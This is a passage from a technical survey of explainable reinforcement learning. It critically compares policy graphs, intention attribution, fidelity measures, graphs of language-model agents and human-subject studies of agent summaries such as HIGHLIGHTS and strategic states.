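The reliability figure is less impressive than it sounds because it averages only values that have passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it can't fall below 50%. The researchers also calculated it from the graph's own probabilities rather than counting how often the agent fulfilled its attributed intentions in new episodes, so any error from the Markov assumption affects both the intentions and the measure of their reliability.

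None of the desires applied to the cook on the other side of Random 0. It can't reach a pot or the serving counter, so it never had an intention, even though its pair earned 395 points. Its job is to pass onions and dishes across the counter, and a desire to put things on the counter would probably cover much of what it does. In a third kitchen, another cook was never in a state where it could fulfil any of the desires, because it had failed to learn and behaved randomly while its partner did all the work. A lack of intentions can therefore mean either that the agent is bad or that the list of desires leaves out what a competent agent does.

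To tell these cases apart, the researchers plot the agent's intentions over an episode and look for stretches where it has none or doesn't fulfil the ones it has. In one Random 0 episode, the cook with the human-like partner had no intention between steps 200 and 280. Both pots were full of soup, and the partner kept passing onions instead of a dish. After step 300, the cook stood beside the serving counter with soup in its hands, but kept turning and trying to pick up an onion. This situation was missing from the graph, and the researchers suspect that the cook had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while carrying soup. The plot led them to the fault, but they had to examine the states to work out what was wrong.

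Adding more desires can make the results less informative, although the 2025 paper says there is no drawback because interpretability increases and reliability is unaffected. If someone registered a desire for every node, consisting of the agent's most common action there, nearly all of the behaviour would count as intentional, but the user would learn nothing. The share of explained time is informative only if the desires are few and are goals that a person would recognise.

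### Desires on the road

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in cities. They described the car's situation with eleven features, such as its speed, its position in the lane and whether there was a pedestrian ahead. They defined both safe desires, such as braking for people at a crosswalk, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. Although the title refers to autonomous vehicles, people drove the cars, according to the group's website, HPAI-BSC. The method also works for human drivers because it needs only observations.

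The car had some intention 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance of fulfilling it. Most of that 75.7% comes from the desire to keep to the lane. The car fulfils this desire if it is aligned with its lane and goes straight, accelerates or brakes, which covers nearly everything a driver does on a straight road. The more interesting desires were rare. The car intended to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% chance of doing so. The paper gives the same 83.6% for stop signs and traffic lights, which may be a copying error.

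Unsafe intentions accounted for 6.2% of the time. By day, the car intended to ignore a stop sign 3.6% of the time and to stop or brake for one only 2.6% of the time. The definitions exaggerate the problem, because the dataset has two frames per second and every frame near a stop sign in which the car isn't braking or stopping fulfils the desire to ignore the sign. A driver who rolls towards the sign for two seconds and then brakes properly would add to both the 3.6% and the 2.6%.

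At night, the car never intended to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a weakness in the car's vision, wrong labels, or a lack of stop signs where the night scenes were recorded. The definitions rule out weak vision. The two desires cover the same states and together include every action, so any state near a stop sign would have an intention of at least 0.5 for one of them. The program also takes the signs from a map, not from the camera. The night graph must therefore contain no states near a stop sign, so the result reflects the data rather than how the car drives.

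In one scene, another car cut in and the driver braked hard. Asked why, the program answered that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of an expected increase of 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but nobody had registered that as a desire. Montese and colleagues acknowledge the omission, and readers can tell from the tiny increase that the answer is poor. Still, when the true purpose is not among the registered desires, the program can give an irrelevant one instead of reporting that it has no answer.

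### Whether a probability is an intention

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues borrow their definition of an intention from earlier research on rational agents: a state of affairs that an agent aims at and commits to. Agents often bring about things they don't aim at, so the probability of an outcome is different from an intention to bring it about. Suppose the cell below the door has a doormat, and a user registers the desire to go up from the doormat. The courier crosses it on every delivery, so it would have an intention of 1 to do this from anywhere on the grid, although the doormat makes no difference to its route.

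In the experiments, for example, the method attributed some intentions, with high reliability, to a cook that acted at random, in states where random moves soon happen to fulfil a desire. The cook spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states, so the overall figures still distinguish it from a trained cook. But a user who asked about one of those states would get an answer that looked the same for both cooks. The threshold can also remove an intention when an agent is aiming at something unlikely. In this respect the values resemble Acharya and colleagues' strategy labels, which record the next milestone whether or not the agent was pursuing it.

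The researchers anticipate this objection and concede that attributing intentions may not be right "from a formal perspective", that not all agents have explicit intentions, and that such attributions can mislead people. They reply that people attribute goals to machines anyway, usually after watching a few examples, and that the method turns these guesses into quantified hypotheses. They argue that the attributions should be judged by whether they are useful, reliable and understandable. This is a good defence of the values as forecasts, but a weaker defence of answers to "Why?", because an answer that names a purpose implies that the agent would have acted differently without it.

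Montese (2026), a member of the group, raises another problem in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. The intention value combines what the agent chooses with what the environment allows. In the example with an intention of 0.54, the 60% chance of reaching the counter might be due to a slippery floor, or to the cook turning back 40% of the time. Montese proposes also calculating a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. With the slippery floor, the potential is 0.6, so the cook is doing nearly all it can. If the cook turns back by choice, the potential is 1, and the cook seems much less committed. This would be an improvement, but it still wouldn't identify the doormat as irrelevant, since the courier's actual and potential intentions there are both 1.

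Her thesis also aims to explain how agents rank goals they pursue at once, such as changing lanes and staying safe. The published method treats each desire separately. She leaves open whether explanations based on purpose can be reliable for agents that contain large language models.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, propose defining intentional action by five features instead of one: conflict level, cognitive control, memory, endogeny and pattern complexity. They draw the features from neuroscience and express each as a measure from information theory. Their definition could in principle distinguish a purposeful agent from one that merely tends to reach a certain state, but it requires much more than a probability read off a graph.

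### Actions that the agent never took

One way to test whether the courier is aiming for the doormat is to move the doormat and see whether the courier follows it. A policy graph can't show whether it would, because the graph contains only what happened while the agent behaved as usual.

The same limit affects questions such as "Why didn't you go left?" Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking why the agent would go left, asking the same about the action it took, and comparing the answers. This fails if the agent rarely or never went left in that state, because the graph then has little or no information about what would follow. They write that answering such questions properly requires a causal model, not just observational statistics.

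More recordings of the same agent wouldn't always help. Suppose a cook enters a narrow corridor only when its partner is out of the way, and the graph has no predicate for the partner's position. In the recordings, the cook always gets through. A user who consults the graph to predict what would happen if the cook entered now would conclude that it would get through, even when the partner is standing in the corridor. The graph gives P(s′ | a, s), the probability of the next state when the agent chose the action for its own reasons. The user needs P(s′ | do(a), s), the probability when somebody makes the agent take the action regardless of those reasons.

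The 2025 paper proposes estimating the second probability by having an agent with access to the environment deliberately visit states and try actions missing from the graph. The results would form what the researchers call an interventional world model. CAPS already forces single actions in a simulator to answer "what if" questions. Nobody can go back and make the drivers in nuScenes accelerate towards a pedestrian, so such questions about them would need a simulator that reproduces the traffic accurately.

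## How closely the summaries match the agent

All six methods replace an agent with something simpler, so each can misrepresent the agent. Their error rates are hard to compare because the methods start from different information and their developers checked them in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | Who supplies the vocabulary | How it groups states | How its developers measured accuracy | Largest task |
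|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah | Log of states and actions | People write predicates | By whether the robot took the action in question | Comparison with an expert's description, no score | CartPole, with ten predicates |
| Acharya and colleagues | Trajectories, real or imagined | A program builds features, experts write milestones | Branches of a decision tree | Accuracy and balanced accuracy on the next milestone or the outcome | 8 × 8 grid with an adversary |
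| Abstract Policy Graphs | Policy, value function and transitions | The task's own binary features | By action, then by features that affect the value | Important features found, actions predicted several steps ahead | PrereqWorld with 15 items (30 for graph size) |
| Bewley and colleagues | Transitions, each with the number of its policy | The task's own features, with labels added by hand | Boxes that make the policies' transitions differ most | Divergence between policies, no test on actions | LunarLander, with eight features |
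| CAPS | States, actions, value estimates, and action probabilities or values | People write predicates, a program combines them | Dense clusters | One-step fidelity | LunarLander |
| Barcelona group | States and actions | People write predicates and desires | Identical strings of predicates | Reward of a surrogate agent | 830 city driving scenes |

Four of the methods can work from recorded behaviour alone, while Abstract Policy Graphs and CAPS also need the agent's value estimates.

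### Four measures of accuracy

The published scores measure different things, so even similar ones can't be ranked against each other. Acharya and colleagues' strategy tree correctly predicted the next milestone 78.36% of the time, while Climent and colleagues' CartPole surrogate kept the pole up in 78.16% of runs.

The courier robot shows how much the measures can differ for a single agent. The table uses the robot's three-node graph, with the groups Fetch, Cross and Climb, for every measure except classifier accuracy. That measure requires a decision tree.

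| Measure | What it compares | Result for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| One-step fidelity | Most frequent action in the node, and the robot's action | Same in 90% of the ten recorded steps |
| Multi-step prediction | Predicted and true chance of reaching column 4 within two steps of the pick-up | 44% predicted, 0% true |
| Classifier accuracy | Predicted and actual next milestone, either pick-up or delivery | 100% correct, with "has the parcel" as the only test |
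| Reward gap | Average reward of the robot and of a surrogate | 4.9 if the surrogate samples its actions, unlimited if it always takes the most frequent one |

The only recorded step that the graph gets wrong is putting the parcel down. The greedy surrogate therefore matches 90% of the robot's actions, even though it never delivers the parcel. The stochastic surrogate does deliver it, but matches only 84% of the actions on average. The greedy surrogate thus has higher fidelity but lower reward.

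*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that matching an agent's actions explains its neural network more than the agent itself, and can attribute decisions to irrelevant features. The reward gap ignores differences in behavior that don't affect reward, such as whether a courier robot goes up or right first when both routes earn the same reward. This is an advantage when checking whether a graph contains what the agent needs for its task, but a drawback for someone who shares a corridor with the robot and needs to know which route it will take.

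Fidelity also depends on how varied the agent's actions are. A summary that always predicts "right" would match 40% of the courier's recorded steps. If an agent drove straight ahead 95% of the time, the summary "it drives straight ahead" would have a fidelity of 95%.

### A high score with every dangerous state wrong

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 recorded decisions. A person is standing in its path in 100 of them, and it brakes in those 100 and no others. Summary A has no predicate for people and predicts that the robot will drive on each time. It also gets 400 ordinary decisions wrong, such as which side of a pallet to pass. Summary B has the predicate and gets all 100 dangerous decisions right, but it gets 600 ordinary ones wrong.

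| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions correct, out of 9,900 | 9,500 | 9,300 |
| Dangerous decisions correct, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 94% |
| Fidelity if each dangerous decision counts 100 times | 48% | 97% |

Anyone who chose by fidelity would pick summary A, which is wrong whenever somebody could get hurt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each action. Reporting those recalls separately would reveal the problem, because A's recall for braking is zero.

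Weighting the decisions also works, but somebody has to choose the weights. VIPER, an algorithm that trains decision trees to imitate an agent, sets weights automatically. As Milani and colleagues describe it, VIPER favours training states where the agent estimates the greatest loss from taking the worst action. The same weights could be used in a fidelity score. However, they depend on the agent's own estimates, so a danger missing from those estimates would get a low weight, and methods that use only observations have no such estimates.

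Success rates have the same weakness. *GUITAR* (2026) built graphs of agents that operate software through its screens, covering eight models and six tasks. How well the agents did in states they rarely visited hardly affected the overall success rate.

### Accuracy and size

Adding nodes can make a graph more accurate. With one node, the best constant prediction matches four of the courier's ten steps. Three nodes match nine steps, and four nodes match all ten. Predicting several steps ahead exactly takes more nodes, because each of the eight states on the courier's route has a different future. A graph with a node for each state is accurate, but it is no longer a summary.

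Other kinds of summary involve the same trade-off. Saulières reports that in a study based on the Mario video game, deeper decision trees came closer to the original agent's performance but were harder to interpret. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, grouped the activity inside the neural network of an agent for Mountain Car, a task whose state has only two numbers. Their first attempt gave 17 clusters, some of which mixed pushing left with pushing right. Compressing the data before clustering gave 42 clusters with finer distinctions, but two plots were needed to keep the clusters' colours distinguishable.

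The best approach is to calculate with a large graph and show people a small one. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) reduced a graph of 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. The smaller graph is easy to follow, but it omits the failures. They reduced another graph from 41 states to 7 by merging states, which put a step that mattered for success in a group of exploratory steps.

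Hiding rare paths has a similar drawback. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) draw graphs of robots' recorded runs and by default hide branches with a probability below 2%. Their user study used 60 runs per task. One run in 60 is 1.7%, so a failure that happened only once could be missing from the graph.

### Changing the agent to fit the graph

Abstract-Train-Abstract, the method in *ATA* (2025), changes the agent so that a graph describes it more accurately. Training on abstract states makes it easier to form large clusters, and the clustering then ensures that all states in a cluster have the same action.

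Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes this kind of training for a different purpose, verifying that an agent is safe. The method divides a continuous range of states into a finite set of abstract states and trains the agent on those.

Suppose one abstract state in CartPole covers pole angles from 0° to 1°. An agent trained on the exact angle might push left below 0.4° and right above it. If the angles are spread evenly, the best single prediction for that state is correct only 60% of the time. An agent that receives only the abstract state as input can't distinguish 0.3° from 0.7°. If its policy is deterministic, it takes the same action across the whole range, so a single prediction is always correct.

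*ATA* reports "competitive rewards", up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, and a 35.7% average improvement in how accurately people predicted the agent's actions. The fidelity figure is the largest gain, and it is unclear whether it is relative or in percentage points. If fidelity started at 70%, a relative gain would bring it to 89%, while a gain in percentage points would bring it to 97%.

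The method started from the observation that graphs with larger clusters had higher fidelity. This is compatible with the rule that more nodes raise accuracy, which holds for a fixed agent because splitting a mixed group improves the predictions. An agent that changes its action at fewer places has larger uniform regions, so a small graph can describe it well. Larger clusters also contain more recorded states, which makes their probabilities more reliable.

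Whether ATA explains the intended agent depends on when it is used. A company that has not yet deployed an agent can train one with ATA and deploy it, so the explanation matches the agent in use. A graph of a retrained agent does not help an inspector assess one that is already deployed, because the two could earn the same average reward and still behave differently in the states that prompted the inspection. ATA also cannot explain the human drivers in the Barcelona group's data, because they cannot be retrained.

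Coarser input can also prevent an agent from responding differently to different situations. If a warehouse robot's abstract state is the same for a person one metre ahead and a person five metres ahead, the robot has to brake for both or for neither. Average reward would hardly reveal the problem if people rarely stood in the robot's path. Because the agent can't recover a distinction missing from its input, the grouping of states needs a safety check before training.

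Developers who are free to choose the agent could train one that is readable from the start. Milani and colleagues describe CUSTARD, a 2021 method in which the agent learns a decision tree directly and needs a neural network only during training. For summaries of an existing network, they caution in their survey that the explanation "is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

### Rarely visited states

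Small samples easily miss rare situations. If a situation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step, CAPS's sample of under 500 steps has at least a 95% chance of missing it. A fidelity test with 2,000 steps would miss it 82% of the time, so the score would probably not reveal the omission either.

One response is to start the agent in unusual states. Remman and Lekkas ran their Mountain Car agent from 100 starting states on a grid covering the full range of positions and speeds. Ten values per feature give 100 states for Mountain Car's two features, but would give 100 million for LunarLander's eight. Starting the agent in unusual states also changes the graph's probabilities, so they no longer show how often the agent meets each situation in normal use.

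Another reply is to show how uncertain each probability is. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, do this for graphs of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. They add one imaginary observation for every possible next group and for the two final outcomes, success and failure:

P = (c + 1) / (n + m + 2)

Here c is the number of times the agent took the transition, n is the number of transitions from the starting group, and m is the number of groups. In the courier's graph, the transition from Fetch to Cross had a probability of 1 based on one observation. With three groups, the estimate falls to 2/6, or 33%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 72%. The wide interval correctly reflects how little one observation shows. The estimate is less useful because it also gives the courier a one-in-six chance of failing at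 the depot, where the pick-up always works.

### Hidden memory

A graph can also fail because the agent's memory holds information that the nodes omit. Suppose a patrol robot alternates between going to room A and room B from a hallway, and its neural network's memory tracks which room is next. The hallway looks the same every time, so no predicate about the robot's surroundings can show where it will go. The graph gives each room a probability of 50%, and its one-step fidelity in the hallway can't exceed 50% however much data it uses. The loop in Topin and Veloso's workshop graph had a similar effect, but there the missing information was in the state, and adding one feature fixed it.

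To account for history, Bauer and colleagues suggest a prefix tree, in which each node stands for the whole sequence of behaviours so far. The patrol robot's tree would have a single path with no uncertainty. But the tree for a robot that chose its room at random would need 1,024 paths to cover ten visits, while the ordinary graph would describe that robot perfectly with only three nodes.

It is therefore useful to test whether memory matters before adding it. Tran-Truong and Le compare a model that uses only the current group with one that also uses the previous group:

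Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probability that each model assigns to the data, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of probabilities each model estimates. A negative Δ favours the model with memory. For 100 exits from the hallway, ℓ₁ is 100 × ln 0.5, or −69.3, and ℓ₂ is zero. The model with memory estimates one more probability, so Δ is about −137 and the test rejects the ordinary graph. If the robot chose at random, Δ would usually be slightly positive.

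Another check tested whether the graph predicted how long successful runs take. In 15 simulated sets of runs with memory, that check rejected none of the graphs, while the comparison of models rejected all of them. For example, the patrol robot takes the same time to make ten visits whether it alternates or chooses at random, so the duration contains no information about the order. A graph can therefore pass one accuracy test perfectly while missing a basic fact about the agent. The comparison of models goes only one group further back, so it could miss a habit that depends on something much earlier.

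### From small tasks to real robots

The largest tasks in the first table are modest. Each of PrereqWorld's billion states is a list of 30 yes-or-no features, and the Barcelona group reduced its real driving scenes to eleven features. Shefin and colleagues went further by testing CAPS on continuous actions, but fidelity was low.

Bauer and colleagues used more realistic conditions, with robot arms that set a table, prepare a tray and put vegetables in a pot. The policies learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but their networks are just as hard to interpret. The program averages the output of the part of the network that processes observations over short stretches of time. It then clusters these averages, links the clusters in the order they occurred, and uses a vision-language model to caption each cluster.

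The edges have no actions, so one-step fidelity doesn't apply. The researchers instead tested whether the clusters matched the parts of each task, estimating where each part began and ended from when the gripper opened and closed. The clusters averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is low, but the test required a close overlap, and the gripper's movements only roughly mark where the parts begin and end.

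The graphs estimated how far a run had progressed much more accurately than the alternatives. Across 43 datasets, their average error was 7% of the task, compared with 16% for the best alternative. They were no better than the alternatives at distinguishing successful runs from failures, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.82 for the best alternative, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Graphs of language-model agents

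Since late 2025, several groups have built similar graphs for language-model agents. These agents record their reasoning and actions in logs that are readable in principle but very long. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, turned 4,000 attempts to fix software bugs into graphs called Graphectories. Each node is a distinct action, and hand-made rules assign it to the phase of finding the bug, changing the code or checking the change. The phase can depend on what the agent has already done. For example, running a test counts as finding the bug before the first change and as checking afterwards.

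Failed attempts had larger graphs and went back to earlier actions more often. Harder bugs also led to more complicated graphs, so this doesn't show that going back causes failure. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a monitor tracked the graph as it grew, warned the agent about problems and sometimes undid its steps. On attempts that had repeatedly gone badly, the share of bugs fixed rose by 11.9% on average.

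According to *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), the logs average 35,664 lines, while the graphs average about 35 nodes. Most of this reduction comes from storing an action's text inside its node. Merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only 10% to 28%, depending on the source. Each graph describes a single attempt, so it is closer to a table of contents for that attempt than to a summary of the agent's policy.

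*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pools attempts by five models at the same task before grouping the steps, much as Bewley and colleagues use one set of groups for several agents. The study covers 7,329 attempts at 427 tasks. People judged 85% of pairs of steps from the same group to be similar, compared with 40% of pairs from different groups. The program then marks groups that often occur in failed attempts as "traps". People who checked 50 traps classed 36% as exploration, so the label doesn't prove that the behaviour was bad. Nian and colleagues call their graphs descriptive rather than predictive, but when they used the traps to trigger a recovery procedure in new attempts at fixing bugs, the success rate in the affected cases rose from 40.4% to 43.5%.

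Language models now also do much of the work of writing a vocabulary. In *ATLAS*, a model proposes categories for an agent's actions and their results, merges those that mean the same, and labels every step. A second program arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges nodes that lead to similar futures. Nodes with the same label can stay separate if what follows them differs, which keeps some of the agent's memory in the graph. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried it on an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. They then used the graphs to suggest one step at a time to a smaller model, whose successes rose from 1 to 23 in 60 attempts. This resembles the surrogate test, but the guidance also included warnings about repetition and dead ends, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graphs alone.

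A vocabulary made for one set of runs is hard to reuse elsewhere. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compiled a general vocabulary with 10 kinds of action and 120 detailed categories. When two people used it to label 20 new descriptions taken from research papers, their agreement on the kind of action was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentences from papers are probably easier to label than raw logs.

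*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) produces classifier-based summaries. A language model proposes features of an agent's text and records each as present or absent. A decision tree then finds which features separate successful runs from failures, and the program uses them to improve the agent's instructions. The program tests each tree on runs left out of its training, averages the scores for successes and failures with equal weight, and discards the tree if the average is below 0.6. Discarding explanations with weak evidence is sensible, and the 2020 milestone trees had no such rule. But the threshold is low, since a tree that scores 0.9 on successes can pass with only 0.3 on failures.

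Most of this work describes past runs, and little of it tests how well a graph predicts new ones. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) does test this. Four agents checked 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code, and the program sorted their steps into 29 behaviours. On new runs, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, equivalent to narrowing 18 equally likely options to 10, so the graph is a weak guide to the next step. Adding the previous behaviour helped by at most 0.02 bits, so the lack of one more step of memory clearly does not explain the weak predictions, though the agents may still have used details from earlier in the run.

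### Causes inside the agent

Even a perfectly accurate graph of an agent's behaviour doesn't show why the agent behaved that way. In one of Dar's cases, two agents read the same three files in the same order and searched for the same pattern, but one concluded that the code had a security flaw and the other that it didn't. Across all the warnings, pairs of models that disagreed had investigated almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. The difference arose in how they judged the evidence, and a graph of their actions doesn't include that judgement.

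Remman and Lekkas, and Bauer and colleagues, group states by activity inside the network. This shows which situations the network represents in similar ways, including some that no one thought to write a predicate for. But activity that accompanies an action may not cause it, and Milani and colleagues warn against letting users infer causes from explanations that show only correlations.

To test whether the activity causes a behaviour, researchers must change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Bauer and colleagues cite experiments that steer robots in this way. A graph could help researchers choose what to test, for example by showing where a robot sometimes grasps a bowl and sometimes misses it. They could then change the activity that differs between the two cases and check whether the robot takes the other branch.

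## Whether people understand the agent better

CAPS is the only one of the six methods whose developers reported testing it on people. The other groups relied on demonstrations or on measures calculated from data. Other researchers later included two of those groups' methods in experiments, but both were at a disadvantage because Hayes and Shah's method had to describe a team of robots and the Abstract Policy Graph had no verbal labels.

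This is typical of the field. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) finds that researchers strongly prefer to measure fidelity and performance, and that those who recruit participants often ask only for their opinions. Studies of other kinds of summary provide some indirect evidence about graphs and classifier rules, and show which measures of understanding to trust.

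### What a study can measure

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do in a given state | A correct answer doesn't require knowing what the agent is working towards |
| Goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Fault | Identify why the agent failed | The result depends on which faults the researchers chose |
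| Better agent | Choose the agent that performs better | A general impression may be enough |
| Confidence | Rate how sure they are of an answer | People can be sure and wrong |
| Preference | Say which summary they like or find more useful | People may reward a summary for being pleasant to read |

Researchers can mark people's answers as right or wrong when they ask what an agent will do next, what its goal is, what faults it has, or which agent is better. Predicting the next action is the easiest of these tasks to set up, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a single action explains little. Someone could correctly predict each of the badly trained courier's moves across the grid without knowing that it never delivers.

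Finding a fault is closer to what a supervisor needs to do. Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail. The agent had to gather ingredients and follow a recipe in a modified version of Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game. Of the participants, 37 received explanations and 33 did not. Comparing explanations with no explanation is a weak test, though, because almost any relevant information could help.

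Opinions are still useful because people won't use a summary they strongly dislike. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) recommend recording people's confidence with their predictions to check whether the two are correlated. Unlike an unsure supervisor, one who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for more information.

### Clear explanations and wrong answers

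Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both participants' accuracy and their opinions. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Participants answered four questions for each type of explanation.

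| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 5 |

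Participants were generally overconfident. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easily they could identify the goal from it did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation was a sentence stating the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Such a sentence is clear, but an agent might go left to reach a dot, chase a ghost or escape from one, so a reader can easily infer a plausible but wrong goal.

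Most of the workers in the CAPS study could find a node and read its action. The Ms. Pacman results suggest that this is weak evidence that they understood what the car was doing. A policy graph also shows where actions lead, which might make the agent's goal easier to identify, but Towers and colleagues did not include one.

The better score for the reward forecasts may also be misleading, because an average over several agents can come mostly from one easy case. People identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, since it was the only one whose forecasts included negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

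### HIGHLIGHTS: clips of important moments

Video summaries are the usual rival in studies of this kind. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that runs the agent many times and keeps short clips around the most important states. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When an agent has no action probabilities, CAPS uses the same gap to mark critical nodes.

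The measure works best when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest, as in Ms. Pacman, where a wrong turn next to a ghost can end the game. On the courier's route, a wrong move never wastes more than the time it takes to make and undo it, so the gap is 2 in seven of the eight states and 1 in the other. The algorithm would not rank the delivery at the door above an ordinary step across the grid.

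Important moments can also look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. It replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. This leaves room for different, less important moments.

Amir and Amir tested the original HIGHLIGHTS algorithm on 40 people, who chose which of two Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf and earned a bonus for picking the better one. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. People chose correctly significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In a second study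 with 48 people, the variant with more diverse clips improved choices between the two weakest agents.

When people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. Readers of a policy graph could make the same mistake, since they can't see which situations are missing from the recorded data.

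Understanding can also improve without people noticing. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested bar charts showing how much of each kind of reward an agent expected, such as rewards for speeding up or for changing lanes. They asked 127 participants in a motorway task and 159 in a Pac-Man task to work out which rewards the agent valued more. In both tasks, people who saw the bars gave more correct answers than people who watched videos, but their confidence and satisfaction were no higher. For one fast-driving agent, 55% of answers were correct with bars for the important moments, compared with 26% with video clips of the same moments.

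### Strategic states

APG Gen and CAPS both use the agent's actions to form groups of states. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) argue in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that such groups are too fine-grained for people to follow, so they group states by the agent's likely paths instead. In one of their examples, an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, grouping by action scatters each group across the rooms. Their method recovers the four rooms almost exactly and marks the doors between them as strategic states, the intermediate points that the agent passes through on its way out of a group.

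The program first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. It gives a transition with probability p a length of −log p, so adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the shortest path is the most likely one. For example, transitions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined length of −log 0.4. The program then groups states connected by likely paths. It also favours putting a state in a group if many of the paths from that group to other groups run through it.

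Within each group, the program chooses the strategic states g that maximise

Σ C(g) − λ Σ γ(g, g′)

Here C(g) is the number of most likely paths out of the group that pass through g. The term γ(g, g′) is the probability of the most likely path between two chosen states, in whichever direction is more likely, and λ sets its weight. A door scores well because paths out of the room have to go through it. The second sum penalizes choosing two states right next to each other. In the group that contains the agent's final goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

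Computing all these paths is impossible in a large game, so the program looks only at states within a few moves of a starting position (eight moves, for example, in a small version of Pac-Man). The explanation is therefore local, but Luss and colleagues used it in their user study to ask about the agent's overall goal.

Luss and colleagues trained two Pac-Man agents. EAT had to eat all the food, and HUNT had to eat the pill and then the ghost. Participants saw an explanation and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Half of the 20 questions used strategic states, shown as rows of game boards with the strategic state highlighted at the end. The other half used rules from VIPER's decision trees. To make these rules easier to read, the researchers added boards that showed where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be under each rule.

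A study comparing strategic states with VIPER explanations received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds, five of which were removed as probable duplicates. The remaining participants identified the goal significantly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of those explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the VIPER explanations. They also rated strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding, so both ratings and accuracy favored strategic states in this study.

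The "Unclear" option probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because participants who chose it presumably scored nothing, whereas guessing between the two goals would be right half the time. If they had all guessed instead, VIPER's score would have risen by at least 12 percentage points and the score for strategic states by at most 2.5.

A bigger problem is that the two explanations differ in their pictures as well as in how they group states. Strategic states are shown with complete game boards, where a viewer can see the ghost nearby and a trail of eaten food. VIPER's boards show regions where things might be, and the viewer has to combine three of them. People could have done better with strategic states because of the grouping by likely paths, the pictures, or both. The study is good evidence for the grouping and pictures together, but weak evidence that policy graphs should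 group states by likely paths.

Luss and colleagues also tried the HIGHLIGHTS measure of importance on their agents. For EAT, which loses reward if it eats the pill, the measure picked boards where the agent had to choose between eating the pill and moving away. These decisions are important, but a viewer could easily think the agent was heading for the pill. A critical node in a CAPS graph could mislead people in the same way, since it marks where a mistake would have serious consequences rather than where the agent is trying to go.

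### SySLLM: summaries written by a language model

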